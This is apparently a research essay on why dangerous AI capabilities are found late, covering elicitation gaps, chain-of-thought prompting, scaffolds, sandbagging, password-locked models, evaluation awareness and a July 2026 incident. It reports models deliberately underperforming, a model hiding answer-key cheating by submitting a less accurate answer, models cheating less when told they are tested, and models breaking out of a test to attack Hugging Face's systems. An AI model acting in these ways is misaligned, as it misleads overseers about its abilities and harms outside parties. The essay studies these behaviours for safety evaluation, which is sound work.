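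The average number of steps completed is a more sensitive measure than the number of successful attacks, because even failed attempts add information. It also gives some warning. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the range on average, so someone following the step counts would have expected a later model to finish it fairly soon.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received the newer snapshot. By the time AISI published its May results, the April report was already out of date on what those partners could do.

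### OpenAI's rating of Astra

Confirming a suspected ability can take weeks, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, the level below "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. It still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had reached that level before.

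OpenAI spent part of the interval replacing ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra had scored 100%, so the test could not measure any further ability, and OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two flaws that had not been publicly known.

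Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results are much more direct evidence than any benchmark score about the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

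During the 25 days, as well as testing Astra, OpenAI was delaying parts of its development and strengthening its safeguards, and it has not published how long the tests alone took. On 7 August, without waiting for certainty, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring of the model. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to reach than "meets the threshold", so a developer that acts on it can respond weeks earlier, but will have some false alarms.

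Like Anthropic, OpenAI now also requires new versions of Astra to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before its staff can use them widely as coding agents, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card came out on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra and two days after the Critical rating. Outsiders learned almost four weeks before the release that the model might be at that level, but had only two days' notice that it was.

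## Abilities found after release by better prompting and software

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and reported in a paper that it failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. By July, people playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, had discovered that they could get the model to solve such problems by having a character in the story work through them step by step. They did this without training the model on arithmetic. They had found part of its elicitation gap, the difference between what people have got a model to do and what it could do with better methods.

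The gap between a model's test scores and what it can do can't be measured on the day of release, because nobody yet knows the best way to use the model. Later discoveries set a lower bound on it. If a model is released in May and users raise its score by 30 points in July without changing it, the gap in May was at least 30 points. This holds only if the users brought out an ability the model already had. If they added a new ability, it began in July and its discovery was not delayed.

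### Eliciting a capability and creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They propose that post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviours into the set. The limit is necessary because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so even a very weak model would eventually write a working web browser if it had unlimited attempts.

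A large gain in a score doesn't reveal which of these happened. Li and Liu consider reinforcement learning that rewards good responses but penalises the model for drifting away from its original version. For a good response a and a bad response b, the best trade-off gives

odds of a over b after training = odds before training × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a good response once in a thousand attempts and equally bad ones the rest of the time. If the reward difference divided by β is 5, the trained model gives the good response 13% of the time. At 7 it does so 52% of the time, and at 9 it does so 89% of the time. So slightly stronger training can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. But anyone who had sampled a few thousand responses from the original model, and could recognise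 a good one, would have found the behaviour already there. Li and Liu call this "tail reweighting" and think that it is especially easy to mistake for creation. The natural check is to sample the original model many more times and see whether the behaviour turns up.

Sampling won't find every ability. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. A tester will probably never see a success, and reinforcement learning that rewards only the finished task will have no successes to reward. But if software checks each step and lets the model retry until it passes, the model needs only about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Li and Liu describe such tasks as lying behind a barrier. They attribute the gain to the change in how the model reaches the answer, such as search, tools or checks on intermediate steps,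 and they count this as creating an ability.

Li and Liu were writing about training, and their label fits questions about delay less well when applied to scaffolds. To date a capability, it seems better to keep asking whether people could feasibly have built the software at the time. If any competent programmer could have written a step checker on release day, the capability it enables dates from that day. This is close to Li and Liu's own view, since they accept that what counts as reachable depends on the budget.

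Prompting is the easiest case to classify. An instruction to think step by step contains no information about the answer, so if it raises a model's score, the model must already have had most of the ability. But people can also put a lot of their own work into a prompt. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The writer got the model to split the job into parts, then ran one copy of it to pick out the first number and another to keep a running total. It struggled with larger sums. A commenter warned that the most widely shared examples would be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see. A tester can guard against this by fixing the prompt and running it on new questions without further human input.

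When a model runs inside a scaffold, the scaffold's software may do much of the task. If a model passes a sum to a calculator, for example, the calculator does the arithmetic and the model only has to know what to type. This may not matter to someone worried about misuse, since an attacker gets the answer either way, but it should matter to a forecaster, because if the software did nearly everything, a much weaker model might do just as well with it.

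It is hardest to tell whether a model already had an ability when the ability appears after a short run of further training. The training might have made the model more willing to work through problems step by step, or it might have taught the model facts that its original training text never contained. Sampling the original model's answers helps to tell these apart, but only on tasks where a lucky success is very unlikely. Yes-or-no questions don't qualify, because a model that knows nothing about the subject still gets about half of them right by guessing.

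### GPT-3 and step-by-step reasoning

The best-documented late discovery is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. The writer Gwern Branwen credits it to AI Dungeon players and early users of OpenAI's own interface to GPT-3. In *NN Inner Monologue*, he recounts that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely in 2020, and that the open research group EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered it under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought".

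Branwen's explanation uses the same multiplication as the ten-token table, with steps in place of tokens. On a five-step problem, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from about 59% to 95%. Writing out the steps makes each one easier and more specific, which can raise the success rate per step more than making the model several times larger. GPT-3 also had no memory apart from the text in front of it, so it could use an intermediate result only if it had written it down. Branwen speculates that GPT-3 didn't write out steps by default because people seldom show their working in the kind of text it had learned to imitate.

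The players' evidence that a game character could do multiplication was easy to dismiss, and researchers had some good reasons to wait for better evidence. The LessWrong poster almost gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked, and a reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled reply. In *GPT-3*, a long record of his own experiments that he began in June 2020, Branwen strongly advised against treating the game's model as GPT-3. The game's makers had trained it further on adventure stories, players couldn't control everything that went into the prompt, and the first reply to a custom prompt came from the older GPT-2.

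*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the January 2022 paper that made the technique famous, put a few solved examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written out in each. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak says the paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, although the gap is closer to 20 months counting from the May 2020 announcement. He treats this as a case of people learning, a year and a half later, that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, and suggests that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

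Someone found the ability within about two months of the announcement, and possibly within weeks of first getting access, so the detection delay was short, at least counting from May. Most of the 19 months was a disclosure delay, the time between hobbyists noticing the ability and a well-known paper reporting it. The delay was probably shorter for researchers as a group, because some rediscovered the method in between. Matuschak's worry about pre-release testing applies whichever group was slow, because OpenAI's tests before the announcement missed the ability and the people who found it weren't running planned tests.

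Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the solved examples weren't necessary. They added the words "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, then fed that reasoning back with a request for the final answer. They always took the model's most likely output, so luck in sampling played no part. Here are some of their results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, as percentages of correct answers. The two middle columns differ only in how they asked for a direct answer:

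| Test | Direct answer, wording fitted to the test | Direct answer, after "The answer is" | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, arithmetic word problems with several steps | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 |
| Coin Flip, tracking a coin that may be turned over four times | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 |
| StrategyQA, a commonsense reasoning test | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
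| CommonsenseQA, another commonsense test | 68.8 | 72.6 | 64.6 |

The gains in mathematics are large whichever baseline one uses. The apparent 42-point gain on StrategyQA nearly disappears when the direct question is worded differently, so most of it came from a badly worded baseline prompt. On CommonsenseQA, thinking step by step made the model slightly worse. It made little difference on word problems that needed only one step of arithmetic, as one would expect if the method works by breaking up long problems.

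These figures don't measure what GPT-3 could have done in July 2020, because OpenAI had since trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, using data from as late as June 2021. Anyone using the 2022 model could have gained 61 points on MultiArith by adding five words to the prompt, so 61 points is a lower bound on the gap between that model's measured and actual ability.

Adding eight solved examples to the prompt raised the same model's scores to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Google's PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step, and 70.1% when researchers also sampled several lines of reasoning and combined their answers. A tester who had stopped at step-by-step prompting would have found a big improvement but missed another 27 percentage points.

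### Other low scores that didn't last

GPT-3's chance-level score on the Word in Context test also underestimated the model. The test involves judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, such as "carry" in a sentence about carrying camping gear and one about how far sound carries over water. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021), a post from AI Dungeon's maker Latitude, reports that one of the company's researchers had the model rephrase the two sentences first the previous summer, and it then beat chance. Branwen reports that better prompting raised the score above 70%, compared with about 85% for the best systems of the time.

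Latitude's result suggests that a model of GPT-3's design and size already had at least part of the ability, although PaLM's later success made greater size seem necessary. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) still used the chance-level score as an example, about two years after someone at Latitude had found that it was wrong. A published low score can stay in use after it has been shown to be too low, especially if the correction appears in a blog post about a game, as this one did.

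OpenAI had also tested GPT-3 on French-to-English translation by showing it ten examples first. Branwen reports that Reynolds and McDonell found in 2021 that the model did better with no examples, just a French sentence labelled "French" and a blank labelled "English". With examples in that format, it apparently treated them as a story to continue.

Some apparent corrections are weaker evidence of hidden ability than they seem. Branwen also describes how Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to search for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The game's altered model probably explains some of the difference. But if Marcus and Davis kept only the questions that got wrong answers, some would be answered correctly on a second try anyway. A model that answers each question correctly half the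 time will, on average, solve half of its earlier failures when someone reruns them, even with the same set-up.

### How much difference elicitation makes

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount C of computing power scores p, and the same model with some enhancement scores p*. If an ordinary model would need training compute C′ to reach p*, then

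compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues measured the gain from an enhancement as the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. They searched published results for enhanced models that beat larger ordinary ones, rather than running their own experiments, and this usually gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

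Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Here are a few:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | between 5 and 50 |
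| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

If a developer increases its training compute fourfold every year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth, and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months. A single enhancement with a gain of 5 could have used up nearly all of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped from its policy in October 2024.

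These numbers probably overstate what a typical enhancement does for a typical use. Many of the gains are narrow, while extra training compute tends to help with almost everything. Researchers are also more likely to publish techniques that work than ones that fail, so a survey of published techniques will lean towards large gains. The figure for InstructGPT is very large partly because making a raw model bigger presumably does little to help it follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual estimates but more in the overall pattern. They also didn't know how large the gain from combining several enhancements would be.

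The gains can be much smaller once a developer has done its own post-training. In a 2024 study, METR ran successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks of 12 kinds, including fixing broken servers, building simple websites and answering difficult science questions. With METR's basic scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then gave this version tools for editing files and browsing the web, rewrote the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%.

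The rise from 5% to 30% was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. The rise from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. METR would need about 550 tasks per agent to reliably detect an improvement of that size if each agent were given different tasks, and fewer if both ran the same ones. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two popular agent programs at the time, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. A tester who used an existing scaffold could therefore easily have underestimated the model's abilities.

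The 25-point gain from OpenAI's post-training may be an overestimate, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 8-point gain may be too low, since METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited training service and left out several obvious techniques. The tasks also weren't chosen to test dangerous skills, which OpenAI may have done less to bring out than ordinary ones. METR took the result as tentative evidence that greatly improving a well-trained model isn't easy, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

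Results from 2026 suggest that a scaffold can still matter a great deal. On Anthropic's code-optimisation task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Measured in hours of human work, the standard scaffold brought out less than a fifth of the ability that the experimental one did, far below the 50% assumed in the worked example of the delay formula. This is only one task, but Anthropic was testing its own model and presumably knew it well.

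GPT-6 Astra gives an even cleaner comparison, because the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same day. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text available to the model as it works. The higher score is the better guide to Astra's capability if users can feasibly run it that way. Anyone who saw only the standard score would have thought the puzzles were still far from solved.

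Models can now also build scaffolds for each other. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models help a weaker one, usually GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its parameters. The tests covered theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Each strong model received 195 questions with answers and could write any software around the weak model, test it, study the mistakes and revise it. The researchers then scored the finished scaffold on a hidden test of 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91, and every strong model tested produced some improvement.

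Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and forcing answers into the right format. On one of the four tests, the best harnesses found rules that could answer the questions without much understanding of people. The 0.91 score therefore measures the combined system more than GPT-5.4-mini's grasp of other minds. Forcing answers into the right format, however, can recover answers that the model had already worked out.

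This kind of automation could shorten detection delays, since nobody has to find the right scaffold by chance in a game. Each new model could also improve what older ones can do. In the study, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which suggests that some of the largest gains may be in models that testers have stopped checking. But the strong model needed questions with known answers, so this method finds only abilities that somebody has thought to test.

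### Is the gap still large?

Some people think that released models have a large stock of ability that nobody has drawn out yet, which they call an overhang. If they're right, a trick posted online could make millions of existing users more capable overnight, with no new model for anyone to test. They are generalising from cases like GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues wrote of "enormous zero-shot knowledge" hidden inside language models, and Davidson and colleagues predicted that people would keep finding cheap enhancements and combining them. Branwen wrote that sampling "can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence", so a model may have an ability even if every prompt tried so far has failed to show it.

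It is hard to generalise from GPT-3 because it was a raw text predictor. Developers now routinely train models on step-by-step reasoning, which Branwen noted had become standard by 2023. In Li and Liu's terms, reinforcement learning makes a model's rare good behaviour common. On tasks that a developer has trained this way, users probably have much less left to find, and METR's 2024 results fit that. The original trick of telling a model to think step by step is unlikely to add 61 points to a current reasoning model's score on any task.

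The main question is how far this effect of reinforcement learning extends beyond the trained tasks, and whether it covers scaffolds as well as prompts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that is rewarded, so it should help least with skills that nobody chose to train. It also has trouble with long chains of steps unless partial progress is rewarded. The code-optimisation task counts against the optimistic view. Code speed is easy to score automatically and so is a natural thing to train on, yet a different scaffold still more than doubled the speedup. However, an experimental scaffold may simply let a model search for longer. If so, developers could find most of the missing ability by spending more on each test, without new ideas.

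Companies may also replace models before anyone has explored them fully. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had successors about two months after its announcement. Step-by-step reasoning took about 18 months to get from hobbyists to the famous paper on it. If leading models last only four months, four generations could pass in that time. People who want the best results move to the new model, so abilities nobody found in the old one may remain undiscovered.

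This matters less if discoveries carry over to later models. Step-by-step prompting helped larger models more than smaller ones, so what people learned by exploring GPT-3 was still useful when its successors arrived. But Branwen warned that prompts don't necessarily transfer between models, and a trick that depends on one model's quirks is no use once that model is retired. Once the developer switches off a retired model, its undiscovered abilities are mostly harmless, unless its parameters are public or have been stolen. An attacker can then keep working on it for years.

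To settle the dispute, someone would have to test a model on release day with a good scaffold, then retest the same parameters later, for example after three, six and twelve months, each time using the best methods published since. The tasks would have to stay private, and half of them should be of a kind that the developer did not train on. If the scores barely moved, the overhang would be small. If they rose only on the untrained half, both sides would be partly right. If they rose a lot on both halves, the overhang would be real and a system card's scores would go out of date quickly.

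The tester should also compare the scaffold with the plain model at equal computing power. If the scaffold uses 80 times as much, she should give the plain model 80 times as many attempts and a way to pick out the successes before crediting the scaffold with the gain. If the plain model catches up, she can expect to find similar gains in the next model by using more computing power on release day. Otherwise, the scaffold adds something that more attempts can't replace, and nobody will find the gain until someone invents the scaffold.

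Such a study needs a model that stays the same for a year, which rules out many of the most capable ones because developers update models and withdraw old versions. AI Dungeon's players, for example, saw the quality of their model drop sharply in March 2021. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a model with published parameters, but the best open models trail the frontier, and their developers may have put less work into post-training. To study the strongest models, outsiders would need the developer to keep a snapshot available for testing after most customers had switched to newer versions.

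## Abilities that a model does not show when tested

Poor prompts made GPT-3 look worse at arithmetic than it was. A model can also score badly because it holds back, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. AI researchers call this sandbagging.

Refusal and poor elicitation also lower a score, but they are different problems from sandbagging. Suppose a model does badly on a quiz about forging banknotes. If it declined to answer, the testers can see this in the transcripts and switch to a version without safeguards. If it tried but got confused, a better prompt may help. If it could have answered correctly but gave plausible wrong answers, it was sandbagging, and its transcripts may look the same as those of a model that knows nothing about banknotes.

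Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test might try harder, as students usually do in an exam, so evaluation awareness doesn't imply sandbagging. Sandbagging also doesn't require a strategy. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause it by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it.

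How long an ability stays hidden depends on why tests miss it. When elicitation is poor, measurements still rise as the model improves, so testers usually notice a dangerous level eventually. But if a model always performed as if its time horizon were two hours, tests would show two hours even when the true horizon was four, eight or sixteen, and daily testing wouldn't help. The ability would stay hidden until someone found a way to elicit it or the model used it.

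A very low score can sometimes reveal that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to check whether people are faking an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses at random gets about 25 right, and gets ten or fewer only about once in 7,300 tries. A score of ten suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks option C would score about 25% if the correct answers were evenly spread, so its score would look like that of a model that doesn't know the answers.

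### Password-locked models

To find out whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model that definitely has one. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models, mostly with about seven billion parameters, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password, and compared the resulting scores with those the models got when given the password.

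The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each had its own password. Prompting worked much less well than training, and only when the prompt contained something very close to the password. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't raise the scores.

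Further training had trouble in several situations:

- **The examples were poor.** When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outscored Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude.
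- **The model couldn't imitate the examples well.** This is probably why explanations of faulty code never reached the level that the password unlocked.
- **The examples came from a task the model wasn't locked on.** These did little to unlock the others.
- **There were no examples, and the model almost never succeeded.** Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, and it recovered most of the ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at it, because there were so few correct answers to reward.

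Models locked from the start of training also needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards, though that result comes from very small networks on an artificial task.

These failures matter for unexpected jumps. If a model can do something that no person can, nobody can write a good example for it to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues named this as a case where training may not reliably bring out a hidden ability.

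### Can testers tell which models are holding back?

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI used a contest between two teams to study whether hidden abilities can be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models.

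In the first stage, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. Once they could train the models, the testers classified two of the five correctly.

The same training was much better at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This isn't a serious problem for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because they can train it on an example and record the higher score either way.

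However, she needs permission to train the model. She also needs the right examples, because training on tasks where the models weren't underperforming didn't work. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals it developed itself. They tested only ten models, including those from a practice round, and only on tasks with clear right answers.

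### Evaluation awareness in current models

Models have recognised tests for some time. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was in a test during an information-retrieval task, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, among models with published parameters, larger ones are better at detecting tests.

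A model may also register that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary prompts, but not that the distinction affects their answers.

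Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports two kinds of awareness of being tested. The model may state its awareness in its answer or written reasoning, or the awareness may be "latent", meaning that researchers infer it from the model's internal activity. In simulated conversations designed to test the model's behaviour, Anthropic found some sign of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unstated, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. About 29% of the conversations contained latent awareness. The 7.6% and 29% figures come from the same tests, so a rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts turns or conversations. In a sample of real work inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed latent awareness, and the model never stated it.

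Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in an early version of the model. That version then behaved somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it, so test awareness had probably made the model look a little better behaved than it was. The experiment did not measure whether awareness also lowers scores on tests of ability.

Later models seem to recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, Mowshowitz writes that its evaluation awareness is much higher, but that the evidence is mixed on how much this matters.

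In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

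cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the figures from the new system card. Anthropic counted a transcript if the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a real choice. By that standard, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts counted, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 29%, which didn't require any effect on a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't published how the choices changed. A model that tried harder in tests and one that held back could get the same rate.

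*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. After peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. The experiment also measured what the models chose to do, and a model that cheats less during a test may be just as able to cheat.

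### Anthropic's check for sandbagging

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview was holding back on tests of dangerous abilities. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade 1,000 transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar behaviour. Of these, 597 came from biology tests of a version without safeguards, and the rest from other tests of the final model. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a low cut-off, all from AI research tasks.

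Most of the cases were not sandbagging. In four, for example, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and handed in a worse answer. In five, it refused only after submitting a good answer, so its score didn't drop. One case was possible sandbagging. The model had used the answer key to build several solutions, then submitted a less accurate one because a perfect result would look suspicious. The task was pass or fail, and the model reasoned that the answer it chose would pass easily. It was trying to hide cheating rather than ability, but Anthropic still found the overall pattern concerning and hadn't seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

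The main weakness of this check is that the grader could judge only what the model had written. If a model chose to give a wrong answer but wrote nothing about that choice, it would probably have received a low score for sandbagging. The number of transcripts is a smaller concern. To hide an ability from testers who report its best result, a model would have to hold back on almost every attempt, so visible sandbagging would probably show up many times in 1,000 transcripts.

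### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it. How reassuring this is depends on the chance, m, that a model with the ability would get the same clean result. If the test never gives false alarms, then

odds that the model has the ability, after a clean result = odds before × m

If the odds were even beforehand and m is 0.1, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%. If m is 0.8, the probability falls only to 44%. The case for distrusting clean results is that m may be high:

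1. Models can often tell a test from real use.
2. A model that can tell the difference can underperform without testers noticing.
3. Some models will do this on tests of dangerous abilities.
4. Testers' usual methods won't bring the ability out anyway.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In most turns, Mythos Preview showed no sign of being aware that it was being tested, but those conversations were designed to seem real. A list of multiple-choice questions about viruses is presumably much easier to recognise as a test.

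The second is true of at least some models on some tasks, including GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI's testers pushed it. The type of task seems to matter. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts to heighten models' awareness of being tested, and the models underperformed more. But when asked to write programs, they mostly said they intended to underperform and then wrote correct code. If this holds for frontier models, tests of programming may be harder to sandbag than tests of knowledge.

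The third premise is the most doubtful. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two well-known experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if more than half its answers were correct. Both models underperformed, which shows that models can sandbag. But because the researchers supplied the instruction or the incentive, the experiments don't show how often models would sandbag without such prompting. Anthropic's single doubtful case is some evidence that they rarely do, but the check can't detect sandbagging that leaves no written trace.

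Sceptics of the argument have better grounds for rejecting the fourth premise. In both password experiments, a little training on good examples usually recovered the hidden ability, however the model responded to prompts. So m would be low even for a model that was trying to hide something, if password-locked models are a fair guide to such a model.

Training a model on a task can reveal abilities it would not otherwise show, but testers don't always do this. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, it didn't train the model on those tasks, and it gave possible sandbagging as one reason for its limited confidence in the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

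When a test finds no sign of an ability, the result is therefore fairly reassuring if testers first trained the model on good examples of the task, and much less so if they only prompted it. In some fields, testers could check answers they couldn't produce themselves. For example, a program can confirm that an attack on a computer worked, so testers could use reinforcement learning without any examples. But if the model hides its ability so consistently that no attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and testers would see the same failures as from a model without the ability.

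## Abilities first revealed by incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models went outside the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was a discovery by incident, in which a real-world event reveals an ability, or a model's readiness to use it, that tests had missed. It counts as one even though a test was running, because the test wasn't designed to produce or score the break-in.

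### What a model can do and what it does

Testers of dangerous skills usually tell a model to do something and count how often it succeeds. That measures what the model can do. What it does when nobody has asked is a separate matter, and researchers call a model's readiness to act in a certain way its propensity. An incident depends on both:

expected number of incidents = N × a × s

N is the number of times people run the model, a is the chance that it attempts the act in a given run, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

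Suppose a model tries to break out of its restrictions once in 1,000 runs and succeeds in one attempt out of five. A team that watches 500 ordinary runs has about one chance in ten of seeing a breakout. If the team instead orders the model to break out 500 times, it will see about 100 successes. It will then have a good estimate of how often attempts succeed, but no estimate of how often the model makes them unprompted. When the company runs the model 100,000 times, it should expect about 20 breakouts. These may shock its staff, even though they had already measured the model's ability to break out.

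Observers of the same incident can differ on whether the surprise is the AI's ability or its readiness to use it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, treated the intrusion as the work of an unknown attacker using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model. Hugging Face was surprised that an AI system could run such an operation from start to finish. OpenAI already knew that its models were strong hackers and was testing how strong, with some safeguards switched off. It hadn't expected them to attack a company without being told to, in search of answers to the test.

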